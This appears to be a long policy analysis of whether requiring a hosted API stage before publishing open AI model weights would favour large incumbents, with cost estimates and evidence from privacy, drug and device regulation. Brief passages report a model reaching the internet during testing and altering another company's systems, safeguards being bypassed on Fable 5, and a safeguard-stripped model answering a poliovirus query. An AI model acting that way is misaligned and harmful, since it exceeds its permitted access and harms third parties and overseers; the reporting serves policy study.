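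The government has controlled model releases even without a statute. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 that, by Sexton's account, effectively suspended access worldwide. It acted after another company found a way round the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported that officials also made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. MacCarthy calls the federal framework voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or other intervention.

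This baseline matters for the argument about capture because, when officials decide case by case, a company gains from knowing them, and a startup usually knows fewer of them than Amazon or OpenAI does. Sexton says decisions based on relationships look political even when they are not. Amodei compares fair institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect weak parties better than mob justice does. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right to a hearing could help a small developer even if it added some cost.

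The comparison favours clear law over improvisation, but it gives no particular reason to require a hosted stage. A badly written licensing statute could also preserve the discretion that Sexton dislikes. He concedes that putting release authority in the executive branch would give the White House opportunities to interfere. The alternative he considers is private verifiers, but the AI companies would pay them, and they could end up approving models without proper scrutiny.

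Anthropic's draft legislation has also raised doubts about how firmly its proposals would bind large firms. In October, *Politico* published a discussion draft of a federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. If Hashim read the draft correctly, the bill points toward corrosive capture, whereas Sacks had accused the company of wanting rules that were too strict.

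### Weights that nobody can recall

The case for treating open and closed releases differently rests on how long misuse can continue after each. Suppose misuse of a model does additional harm at a rate of *h* per month. If the developer hosts the model, and notices and stops the misuse after *t* months, the total harm is *ht*. If the developer publishes the weights instead, misuse continues for *L* months, until the copies are no longer useful to attackers, and the total is *hL*. With a *t* of two months and an *L* of 24, publishing the weights leads to twelve times as much harm as hosting, even though the model is the same. A legislature could therefore reasonably require more evidence before a developer publishes weights than before it opens an API.

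Both quantities are disputable. If comparable weights are already available, *h* is close to zero and the multiplication hardly matters. If the host overlooks the misuse, *t* may be nearly as long as *L*. Amodei's July post is more cautious on this point than his critics suggest. He says open models "potentially" present a higher risk and wants tests to settle the question. He gives biology as an example of a field where attackers might gain more than defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even at the speed of Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme.

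MacCarthy argues that fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from closed models too, so the ease of removing them is no reason to exempt open models from review. He reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus, and that the model answered. He does not say whether the answer would have worked or went beyond what someone could find in a library, so the example establishes little about marginal risk.

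MacCarthy's example from Meta is more useful. During cybersecurity testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that giving that version away is no reason to test it less, which seems right. But the behaviour was found through testing, not through months of watching API customers, so the case supports review before release but not a hosted stage in particular.

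Irreversibility is still the only argument here that favours an API-first stage over testing alone, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model if real use reveals dangers that testers missed. The strength of the argument depends on how often those dangers are serious enough to justify holding back the weights. Neither Amodei nor MacCarthy offers an estimate.

To limit the damage after a model is published, MacCarthy would require download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon to drop banned models. That would deter ordinary users, though private copies would remain. He would also make compliance a condition of selling or offering any model in the United States, including foreign ones. This answers the objection that American rules would send customers to Chinese open models. It would make the mandate safer but also more valuable to incumbents, because it would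 remove the foreign competition that limits closed firms' gains under a rule for Americans only.

### When a small open developer reaches the frontier

If Reflection AI, which MacCarthy names as an American startup with open models, trained a model equal to the best closed systems while earning little revenue, Anthropic's framework might not cover it, because coverage depends on a developer's revenue or research spending as well as its compute. The principle in Amodei's July post, that all sufficiently capable models need testing, would cover it. Legislators can't write an exemption that spares every small developer and still covers every dangerous model. An exemption based on company size would let the startup release a potentially dangerous model untested, while a rule based on capability would subject the startup to the mandate.

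A high threshold based on capability affects the critics' five arguments in different ways. Developers below it would not have to run servers. Developers above it have often spent so much on training that renting servers adds little to their costs, though the expense could still matter to one that trained its model cheaply.

An open developer above the threshold would still face every duty that assumes it controls the model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model, but nobody can reverse the release of weights. In August he said the right rules would leave room for open-weight models. The two positions are consistent only if the power to reverse a release applies to hosted models and open models have to satisfy the government before release.

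The exemption also leaves the problem of delay, which affects people it was supposed to protect. Many startups train no large models and instead build on weights that others publish. If a hosted stage holds up a new model from Meta for six months, even the smallest startup has to wait that long to download it. The lock-in argument is weaker, because open models below the threshold remain available for most work, but it still applies to businesses that need the newest capabilities and cannot wait.

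The worry that closed firms' habits will define safety may apply even to developers below the threshold. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that new legislation should leave existing liability in place, so that AI companies answer for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. But a court deciding what care was reasonable may look at what the largest developers do, including how long they keep a model on their own servers, and could hold a startup to that standard even if the statute exempts it.

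## What a compulsory hosted stage would cost

Among the developers still covered after an exemption, those that already host their models would pay little extra, so the most important figures are the costs for a developer with no hosting service of its own. Official cost estimates for existing AI laws help little because those laws do not require hosting, so an estimate has to start from component prices and from what open-weight developers do voluntarily.

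### What the developer pays for

A developer's net cost over the stage is

*C* = *F* + *H* + *D* − *R*.

The letters have new meanings here. *F* is the fixed cost of security and monitoring staff, pre-release tests and legal work. *H* is the cost of hosting, *D* is the value the developer loses by publishing late, and *R* is what customers pay for the hosted service in the meantime.

Staff are expensive because misuse can happen at any hour. Staffing one monitoring post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires more than four full-time people, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. At an assumed $300,000 a year each for pay and overheads, five people cost $375,000 for three months. The developer also needs terms of service and a procedure for police requests, and if it has European customers, it must comply with data-protection law for the prompts it stores. A developer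 who only posts weights avoids most of this work.

The fixed cost *F* is much the same for small and large developers, so the burden *F*/*T*, where *T* is the training budget, falls as the budget grows. In practice, a large firm probably spends more on testing because its models can do more. If its fixed cost is *a* + *bT*, the burden becomes *a*/*T* + *b*, which still falls as the budget grows, but towards *b* rather than zero.

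The training budget is a convenient but imperfect yardstick. A startup that spends $5 million on training may have $50 million in the bank. A company that only fine-tunes someone else's model has hardly any training budget, yet it would need the same monitoring staff if the law covered it.

To host a model, a developer must either rent machines or give up other uses of machines it owns. The cost of delay is harder to estimate. If a model's commercial value halves every six months, as assumed earlier, a three-month wait removes about 29% of it. *D* is then $290,000 for a developer whose open release would have been worth $1 million to it, and $2.9 million if the release would have been worth $10 million. Startups that wanted to build on the weights also lose out, but their losses do not appear in the developer's accounts.

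### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a developer hosts a model for 90 days on 32 GPUs, the chips that run most large models, and rents them at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The hosting cost is

90 × 24 × 32 × $2.50 = $172,800.

Adding $1 million for staff, tests and lawyers brings the total to $1,172,800, before counting delay or revenue. That is about 23% of a $5 million training budget and 0.23% of a $500 million one.

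The assumed rent is a little low for late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October prices for Nvidia's H100 GPU. Completed rentals from neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Big cloud companies charge more. IntuitionLabs found that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, listed H100s on 10 October at $5.97 an hour when reserved and paid for in advance, and $6.88 on demand.

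| Case | Hosting | Total with $1 million fixed cost | Share of $5 million budget | Share of $500 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 GPUs at the assumed $2.50 | $172,800 | $1,172,800 | 23.5% | 0.23% |
| 32 GPUs at $2.74 (completed rentals) | $189,389 | $1,189,389 | 23.8% | 0.24% |
| 32 GPUs at $3.53 (median advertised price) | $243,994 | $1,243,994 | 24.9% | 0.25% |
| 32 GPUs at $5.97 (AWS, prepaid) | $412,646 | $1,412,646 | 28.3% | 0.28% |
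| 32 GPUs at $6.88 (AWS, on demand) | $475,546 | $1,475,546 | 29.5% | 0.30% |
| 320 GPUs at $2.74, free to users | $1,893,888 | $2,893,888 | 57.9% | 0.58% |

Even the highest rent adds only six percentage points to the small developer's burden, because most of the bill is the fixed cost of one million. Critics who describe the rule mainly as a demand for servers may therefore be focusing on the smaller cost, at least for a model with few users.

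Availability can matter more than price. On-demand H100s were sold out from February to April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March. A startup legally required to host its model might have found no machines that spring, and the search would have added to its delay. A company with its own data centres could have moved chips from other work.

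Rental terms also favour firms with cash. Contracts of three months or more typically require a quarter of the price in advance, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* describes a scheme that charges the whole reservation fee at booking. A March 2025 example on that page works out at $3.93 per H100-hour, so the October 2026 price is about 50% higher for the same chip.

The shortage may have eased since. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus this autumn, but EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that GPU rents were still rising in November. A statute would remain in force through surpluses and shortages, so its sponsors should not rely on rental prices from any one month.

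### Larger models need more machines

Thirty-two GPUs would be too many for some models and too few for others. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits easily on one server with eight H100s. Renting that server for 90 days at $2.74 per GPU-hour costs about $47,000.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). They would fit in the combined memory of 32 H100s, about 2.6 terabytes, with some space left for users' requests. But SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* reports that Moonshot recommends linked groups of at least 64 chips. AWS rents a rack of 72 linked Nvidia B200 chips for $761.90 an hour, or about $1.65 million for 90 days. SemiAnalysis' April listing gave a composite price of $3.68 an hour for a single B200. If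 a developer could get 72 linked chips at that price, they would cost about $570,000 for the same period.

Hosting therefore costs up to 35 times as much for the larger of these two models, but that model also costs far more to train. This means hosting costs burden small developers less disproportionately than fixed staff costs do. A university needs one server to host a 70-billion-parameter model, while a company with a model the size of K3 already needed a great many chips to train it. The exception is a developer that trains a large model unusually cheaply, for example by distillation, and then has a hosting bill that is large relative to its training budget.

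Hosting a model with a new design takes extra engineering work. K3 combines two ways of keeping track of earlier text, and LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains that almost every part of the design departs from what existing serving software was built for. LMSYS adapted its open-source serving program, SGLang, with help from Moonshot and Nvidia. A small developer with an unusual model might have to do such work itself before its hosted stage could begin, unless the software's maintainers were willing to help before publication.

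### Heavy use and hosting revenue

In the last row of the table, ten times as many people use the service, nobody pays, and the small developer's total cost more than doubles. If customers pay, more use can reduce the net cost.

Let *N* be the number of GPU-hours, *p* the rent per hour and *r* the revenue that each GPU earns per hour. Leaving out delay, the developer breaks even when

*r* = *p* + *F*/*N*.

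With 32 GPUs over 90 days, *N* is 69,120. At a rent of $2.74 per GPU-hour and a fixed cost of $1 million, the host has to earn $17.21 per GPU-hour to break even. With 320 GPUs it needs only $4.19, because the same fixed cost is spread over ten times as many hours. This favours incumbents, since a large host can cover the cost of its monitoring staff with a small margin on each request, while a small host needs a wide margin that its customers may refuse to pay.

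For K3, Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and $15 per million output tokens. If customers send three tokens for every one they receive, the average price is $6 per million. At that price, a developer would have to sell about 198 billion tokens in 90 days, or 2.2 billion a day, to earn back the $1.19 million in the second row of the table. The real requirement would be higher, because Moonshot charges only 30 cents per million for input that its servers have recently processed.

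Few startups could charge as much. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price K3 as a cheap substitute for the leading models. A developer earning 60 cents per million tokens from an ordinary model would need to sell almost two trillion tokens. Prices can also change during the stage. EconoTimes reports that paid use of large models rose 79% between October and November 2026, while the usage-weighted average price fell 39%. Some of that fall may reflect customers moving to cheaper models rather than price cuts, but either could hurt a developer that had budgeted on October's prices.

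A developer could keep its costs down by admitting only a few hundred testers, perhaps using a single server. The basic idea of an API-first stage allows this. But the stage is meant to expose dangers, and a developer with few users has few chances to find them. Legislators would have to either require a minimum level of use, which might bankrupt a developer with no customers, or accept a cheap formality that reveals little.

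A coverage threshold changes the result more than any of these adjustments. If the law applied only to developers that spend at least $100 million on training, the developer with the $5 million budget would pay nothing, and the smallest covered developer would pay about 1.2% of its budget for staff, tests and 32 GPUs.

Delay is then likely to be the largest cost. If the open release of that $100 million model would have been worth $50 million to its developer, a three-month wait would cost $14.6 million under the six-month assumption, roughly twelve times the other costs combined. The developer would recover some of this by selling hosted access. A threshold can therefore even out fixed costs between small and large firms, but it can't even out the cost of delay between firms that release their models openly and firms that keep them closed.

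### What tests and audits cost

The $1 million fixed cost is an assumption, and pre-release testing is its least certain part. Running Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, an automated capability test made up of standard benchmarks, on K3 cost $2,437.41, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Even a hundred such runs would cost less than $250,000.

That figure is a poor guide to the price of a safety evaluation or an audit, because the benchmark cost is mostly the price of the model's own output. A safety evaluation also needs people who can devise attacks, experts who can judge whether an answer about a virus would work, and sometimes trials with volunteers. Repeating the tests on altered copies of an open-weight model adds to the cost. An auditor has to examine a company's records and interview its staff, and the cost of that work hardly depends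 on the number of tokens.

CAISI's $15 million budget gives a rough sense of scale. If the agency did nothing except test 30 models a year, it could spend $500,000 on each. An adequate evaluation may cost more or less than that.

The burden on the small developer depends heavily on the cost of staff, tests and legal work. If that cost is $250,000 instead of $1 million, and the 32 GPUs stay at $2.74, the total falls to 8.8% of a $5 million training budget. If it is $3 million, the total rises to 64%. For the developer with the $500 million budget, the same range is only 0.09% to 0.64%. Anyone who argues that a hosted stage would ruin small developers, or that it would hardly trouble them, needs good evidence on the cost of staff and testing before arguing about the price of GPUs.

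The cost of testing counts as part of the cost of the hosted stage only if the law requires both testing and a hosted stage, or if the developer would not otherwise have tested the model.

### What open-weight developers do now

Moonshot launched K3 on its website, apps and API on 16 July 2026. It promised to release the weights by 27 July, and did so that day. For the 11 days in between, the company ran the service and charged for it. Because Moonshot announced the deadline at launch, it seems to have already decided to publish the model, rather than using the hosted period to test whether it should.

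Moonshot's choice suggests that a short hosted period can suit an open-weight developer that already has an API. For 11 days, anyone who wanted K3 had to get it from Moonshot. The choice is weak evidence about a compulsory 90-day stage, which would last about eight times as long and add monitoring duties that Moonshot did not have to accept.

A longer stage would also hurt a company with few chips. American export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, and an expert quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that publishing weights unlocks computing capacity "that other people have invested in and built up". Until it publishes the weights, the developer has to serve every customer from its own limited supply, using chips that it could have used to train its next model, so the rental price of those chips understates the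 cost of hosting.

Meta opened an API for Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026, as MacCarthy reports, but it plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Meta runs its own data centres and can pay for both the API and the weight release. Hosting version 1.1 might not satisfy a rule that required a hosted stage for the exact model to be published. A strict rule would make Meta host version 1.2 for the full period as well, although a legislature could accept experience with a close predecessor if the changes were small.

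The French company Mistral released the weights of its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 by posting a file-sharing link, with no hosted stage. It has since built a paid API and offered some models, such as Mistral Medium 3 in 2025, only as a service or through private installation for business customers. Paying customers and investors cover the cost of its servers. Mistral could meet a hosting rule today, but it might have struggled when it released its first model, only a few months after it was founded.

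Non-profit and university projects have less reason to build a hosted service. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit, publishes the weights, training data and code of its OLMo models so that researchers can study how they work. Philanthropy and grants fund its free public demonstration. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to an Ai2 project to build open models for science, but that money is for research, not for running a round-the-clock service.

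The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on a public supercomputer and published the weights at launch. The telecoms company Swisscom offered it to business customers, and a non-profit project called Public AI gave the public access using partners' computing capacity. The universities did not have to run a commercial service to provide hosted access, because other organisations agreed to pay for it.

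Neither project is near the capability of the leading closed models, so a high threshold would exempt both. If a low threshold covered them, they could afford to rent a server but would find it harder to pay staff to monitor it at night, because they have no income from customers.

### Whether independent hosts remove the burden

A developer with no servers could hand the weights to a hosting company, which would run the model, bill customers and pass on a share of the revenue. The host can also spread its staff over many models. If the $375,000 monitoring post described earlier covered 100 models, it would cost $3,750 per model. A developer with a single model can't match that by hiring its own staff or renting its own machines, so shared hosting is the best answer to the claim that small developers could not afford a hosted stage.

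On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to competing hosts. Publication brought more suppliers that day but little price competition, since most charged the same as Moonshot. However, prices on launch morning are a poor guide to prices a month later.

The hosts had prepared before K3's weights became public. vLLM (2026), an open-source project whose software many of them use, reported five days earlier, on 22 July, that partners approved by both Moonshot and the vLLM team had begun testing how to deploy the model. During a compulsory hosted stage, a developer without servers would have to go further and give its host a working copy of the weights before publishing them.

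Handing the weights to a host creates a legal problem as well as a security risk. If an API-first rule used the FRONTIER Act's July definition of "deploy", which covers giving a copy to any third party, the private transfer to a host might count as the release the rule was meant to delay. The drafters would need to exempt transfers to hosts that keep the weights secure. Each additional host is also another place from which the weights could leak, as LLaMA's did. A developer might have to pay for security checks on its host, which would bring back some of the fixed cost it had hoped to avoid.

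Hosts also choose which models to serve. They want to serve K3 because customers will pay frontier prices for it. A research model with a few hundred users would leave their chips idle, so a host would probably ask the model's developer for a fee or a guaranteed minimum. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recommends a strategy for public-interest computing that covers running models as well as training them, which could include hosting such research models.

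Licence terms can give the developer some bargaining power. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot can therefore ask large hosts for payment after the hosted stage ends and the model is published, so it could keep some of its hosting income. An unknown startup could copy the clause, but large hosts might decline to offer its model.

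Together and some other hosting firms are independent of the leading closed developers, but the largest cloud companies are not. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google builds frontier models itself. If small developers could comply with an API-first rule only by renting from these companies, part of their revenue would go to their competitors' backers. Those companies would also see which new models customers wanted before anyone else could download them.

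## What comparable rules have done to competition

Because there is no compulsory hosted stage to study, the most useful evidence comes from European privacy law, American approval of drugs and medical devices, and payroll data on compliance work. There are forecasts of the effects of AI laws, but hardly any measurements.

### Privacy law and web vendors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since 25 May 2018, limits what firms may do with personal data. It covers nearly every firm that handles data on people in the EU, wherever the firm is based, and regulators can fine violators up to 4% of their global revenue. The GDPR resembles a staged-release mandate only in that it adds fixed costs and legal risk; it has no approval stage.

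Most websites load code from outside vendors that place adverts, count visitors or serve videos. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 popular websites, using a connection that appeared to be in France. They scanned the sites just before enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began in May 2018, and 13 more times by early December. Within a week of the start of enforcement, the average site had dropped about 15% of its vendors.

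To see which vendors lost out, they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms, with shares in per cent:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of 100 equal firms scores 100. The index would stay the same if every vendor lost the same fraction of its customers, so it can help distinguish a rule that shrinks a market from one that favours the market's leaders.

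The index for all vendors rose about 17% in the first week, from 146 to 171. In advertising it rose 25%, from 348 to 436. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Among vendors not owned by Google or Facebook, concentration fell by about 6%, so the advantage went to the two largest companies rather than to big vendors in general.

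Most of this effect had disappeared by December. The overall index was within 1% of its starting point, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues had no valid comparison group, because the law also changed how sites outside Europe treated their visitors. They therefore caution against attributing the later figures to the GDPR alone. Sites had been adding vendors for years and may have resumed doing so. They may also have stopped worrying about enforcement, since regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. If weak enforcement explains the recovery, a well-enforced rule could have a more lasting effect on competition.

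The measure is also limited because it counts the websites a vendor serves, not its revenue or prices. An index of 171 still indicates a very fragmented market, since the American merger guidelines of the time set the threshold for a highly concentrated one at 2,500.

Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration increased. Sites with audiences outside the EU also reduced the number of vendors they used, which makes a clean comparison group hard to find. A study of internet traffic between networks, cited by Johnson and colleagues, found no effect from the GDPR, probably because these vendors account for little of that traffic.

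Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites kept the large vendors because they offered a better product or a lower legal risk. A bank choosing an AI model might reason similarly if it could be liable for the model's mistakes. But an API-first rule would put the duty on the developer and give the bank no new legal reason to prefer a famous supplier. The vendor study is therefore a better guide to the effects of vague liability rules than to those of an API-first rule.

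### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) report much larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps arrived fell by 47.2%.

Janßen and colleagues also asked whether the missing apps would have mattered. A rule that reduces the number of new products reduces their total use by the same percentage if nobody can predict which will succeed, but by much less if developers can predict success and abandon only the failures. They found that the number of apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches. From this they estimate that the value consumers get from apps would be 32% lower in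 the long run. The 32% figure comes from an economic model, whereas the entry and exit figures are counts.

In *Response* (2022), Oxford computer scientists Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns dispute the cause of the exits. They point out that Google was removing old and low-quality apps from its Play Store at the time. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no similar drop. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue.

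This objection is strong against the exit figure but weaker against the figure for new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that launches on Apple's store also fell by about half, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. But the decline on both stores began before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were anticipating it or because the app market was maturing anyway. In Janßen and colleagues' 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The GDPR did deter some developers, but it may not have caused the whole drop.

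The study counts apps and does not track their developers' market shares, so neither number shows that large developers gained at the expense of small ones. The size of the effect is also a poor guide to frontier AI. One person can build an app in a few weeks, so a lawyer's bill may exceed the cost of development, while an AI developer above a high coverage threshold has already spent many millions on training. But success is hard to predict in both markets, so if a mandate deters several new AI developers, legislators cannot assume that all of them would have failed.

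### Money for startups

A fixed cost can also hurt small firms by making investors reluctant to fund them. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the EU with deals in the United States and elsewhere between 2014 and 2019. Their method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of the law as

(EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before).

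The American figures stand in for what would have happened in Europe without the GDPR. On this estimate, the number of monthly deals for EU ventures fell by 26.1% relative to American ones. First funding rounds fell by 17.8%. Deals involving foreign investors fell by 22.2%, compared with 12.1% for deals involving investors from the venture's own country. According to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by INFORMS, which published the journal version, the drop was 30.3% for ventures up to three years old. The effect was largest in the first six months, and part of it persisted into 2019.

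The method also attributes to the GDPR the effects of anything else that made Europe and America diverge after May 2018. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same economists, addresses part of that problem by also comparing industries that depend heavily on data with industries that do not. A general slowdown in European funding would affect both kinds and cancel out. The study still found a 19.2% relative fall in funding rounds that included American investors and no European ones. This is a narrower outcome than the total number of deals, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

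Fewer startup deals probably mean fewer future competitors, though neither team measured whether established firms gained market share. Jia and colleagues warn against generalising their results to other laws. They suggest that foreign investors pulled back most because they knew less about local enforcement and compliance costs. If so, an AI rule with vague duties would deter investors more than one with a published threshold and a fixed end date, even if both cost developers the same. A threshold would still worry investors somewhat, because they usually hope the AI startups they back will grow past it.

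### Drugs and devices that need approval

Drug regulation is the closest established parallel to a licence for releasing AI models. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, whereas privacy law lets a firm launch a product first and answer questions later. The 1962 amendments to the drug law required trials showing that a drug was effective as well as safe.

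In *Regulation and Firm Size*, Thomas (1990) estimated how FDA rules affected the research productivity of drug companies of different sizes, using British trends to represent what would have happened without the rules. Smaller American companies suffered what he calls "devastating reductions" in productivity. The largest became only moderately less productive and appear to have gained overall, because weaker competition raised their sales by more than the rules cost them. Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this pattern. Of the studies here, Thomas's supports the entrenchment argument most strongly.

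Britain is an imperfect comparison because it introduced its own drug-safety checks in the 1960s. The result also concerns a rule far more demanding than a hosted stage. A drug company must pay for clinical trials before it earns anything from a drug, while a developer in an API-first stage can charge for access from the first day.

Thomas's finding does not show that large companies used political influence. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) looked for such influence in 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, including many it had not approved. Bigger companies got faster decisions, but the study found no consistent evidence that lobbying budgets or other signs of political clout shortened reviews. Up to 70% of the advantage arose because the FDA knew the large companies from earlier submissions and because it hurried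 the first drugs for a disease, when pressure from patients was greatest. Familiarity alone accounted for 30–55% of the advantage.

This is incumbent advantage without capture, as defined earlier, though a lobbying budget is too crude a measure of influence to prove that the FDA was free of capture. The researchers also lacked company data for many of the drugs, and their model treats rejected drugs as still waiting for approval. They cite a 1999 study by Mary Olson that found the large-firm advantage had disappeared in more recent years, so the advantage may depend on how a regulator works rather than being a permanent feature of approval.

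The familiarity effect would probably carry over to any AI rule that relies on an examiner's judgement. An agency that has tested ten models from OpenAI would know how the company runs its evaluations and whom to call with a question. A startup submitting its first model would still have to explain its methods and establish contacts. A hosted stage that ends automatically after 60 days, with no examiner, would not give OpenAI this advantage.

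For medical devices, being first can be a disadvantage. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited 34% longer than the companies that followed it. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies waits of about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for a follower. She estimates that the delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market, and finds that the novelty of the technology explains little of the delay. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports her related finding that the share of firms short of money was 25–52% lower among pioneers than among followers. This could mean that small firms avoid going first because approval takes longer, but they may also lack the money to invent a new kind of device.

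Stern's result suggests that a new AI review could both help and hurt the large developers' rivals. The first developers to pass through it would probably be the large closed ones, which would bear the expense of finding out what the regulator wanted. Smaller developers could then copy the paperwork. But regulators' experience would be with closed models, so the first open-weight developer to reach the threshold would be a pioneer in its own category. It would also lose more from a delay than a device maker does. If a model's value halves every six months, as assumed earlier, a 7.2-month wait removes about 56% of it.

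The clearest evidence of cause and effect comes from cases where the FDA relaxed its rules for medical devices. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compares types of device that the agency moved to a less demanding class with types it left alone. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. When the FDA moved devices from the strictest class to the middle one, the number of companies entering with their first approved device rose tenfold, while entry by companies already selling other approved devices rose fourfold. Patent filings tripled, with the largest increases among small firms and those with little regulatory experience. When the agency moved devices from the middle class to the lightest, first-time entry tripled and the prices of procedures using those devices fell by a quarter. Rogers found no significant increase in serious injuries or deaths from defective devices.

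These results support the critics' view that demanding approval requirements keep inexperienced firms out. Rogers cites estimates that approval cost an average of $75 million in the strictest class of devices and $24 million in the middle one, far more than the roughly $1.2 million in the earlier hosted-stage example. The devices were also established products, such as soft contact lenses, with years of safety records. The findings therefore support relaxing an AI rule once a given level of capability has proved manageable, but they are weak evidence against reviewing a capability that nobody has seen before.

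Approval can also help a small firm by persuading buyers to trust it. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared European and American medical device rules and found patterns consistent with buyers learning valuable information from the stricter American tests, although testing also made entry slower and more expensive. A hospital that had never heard of a startup might buy its AI model if a respected agency had examined the model. A mandatory period of API-only access would provide no such endorsement if nobody inspected the model. Customers would learn a little from seeing the model in use, but they could learn the same from a voluntary launch.

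A licensing system for AI would reach far fewer firms than the FDA does. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models that borrows mainly from aircraft certification, argues that few models would need regulation because dangerous capabilities require large investments. Most startups would therefore avoid the cost that Thomas measured, though the drug evidence is still relevant to a small company that reaches the threshold. The proposal would also require permission before training starts, so a developer could fail to get approval before it had a model to host.

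### Compliance work across the economy

Studies of single industries may be misleading, because researchers tend to choose heavily regulated ones. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured compliance work across the whole economy. They scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each related to regulation, then applied the scores to payroll data from about 1.2 million American workplaces between 2002 and 2014. On their narrowest definition, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance.

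Compliance spending as a share of wages rose with firm size until firms had about 500 employees, then declined. If compliance were purely a fixed cost, the share would have fallen steadily as firms grew. The share was 47% higher for mid-sized firms than for the smallest and 18% higher than for the largest, so the largest firms still spent about 25% more relative to wages than the smallest. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to exemptions for small firms, and the decline to large firms concentrating the work in specialist staff. They found no evidence that lenient enforcement explained it.

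The figures cover only firms already in business, so they exclude founders who gave up after reading the rules. They also omit several costs that matter to a newcomer: the one-off cost of learning the rules, work sent to outside lawyers, and profits lost through delay. A two-person company is more likely than a bank to rely on an outside lawyer, so the burden on the smallest firms is probably higher than the payroll data suggest.

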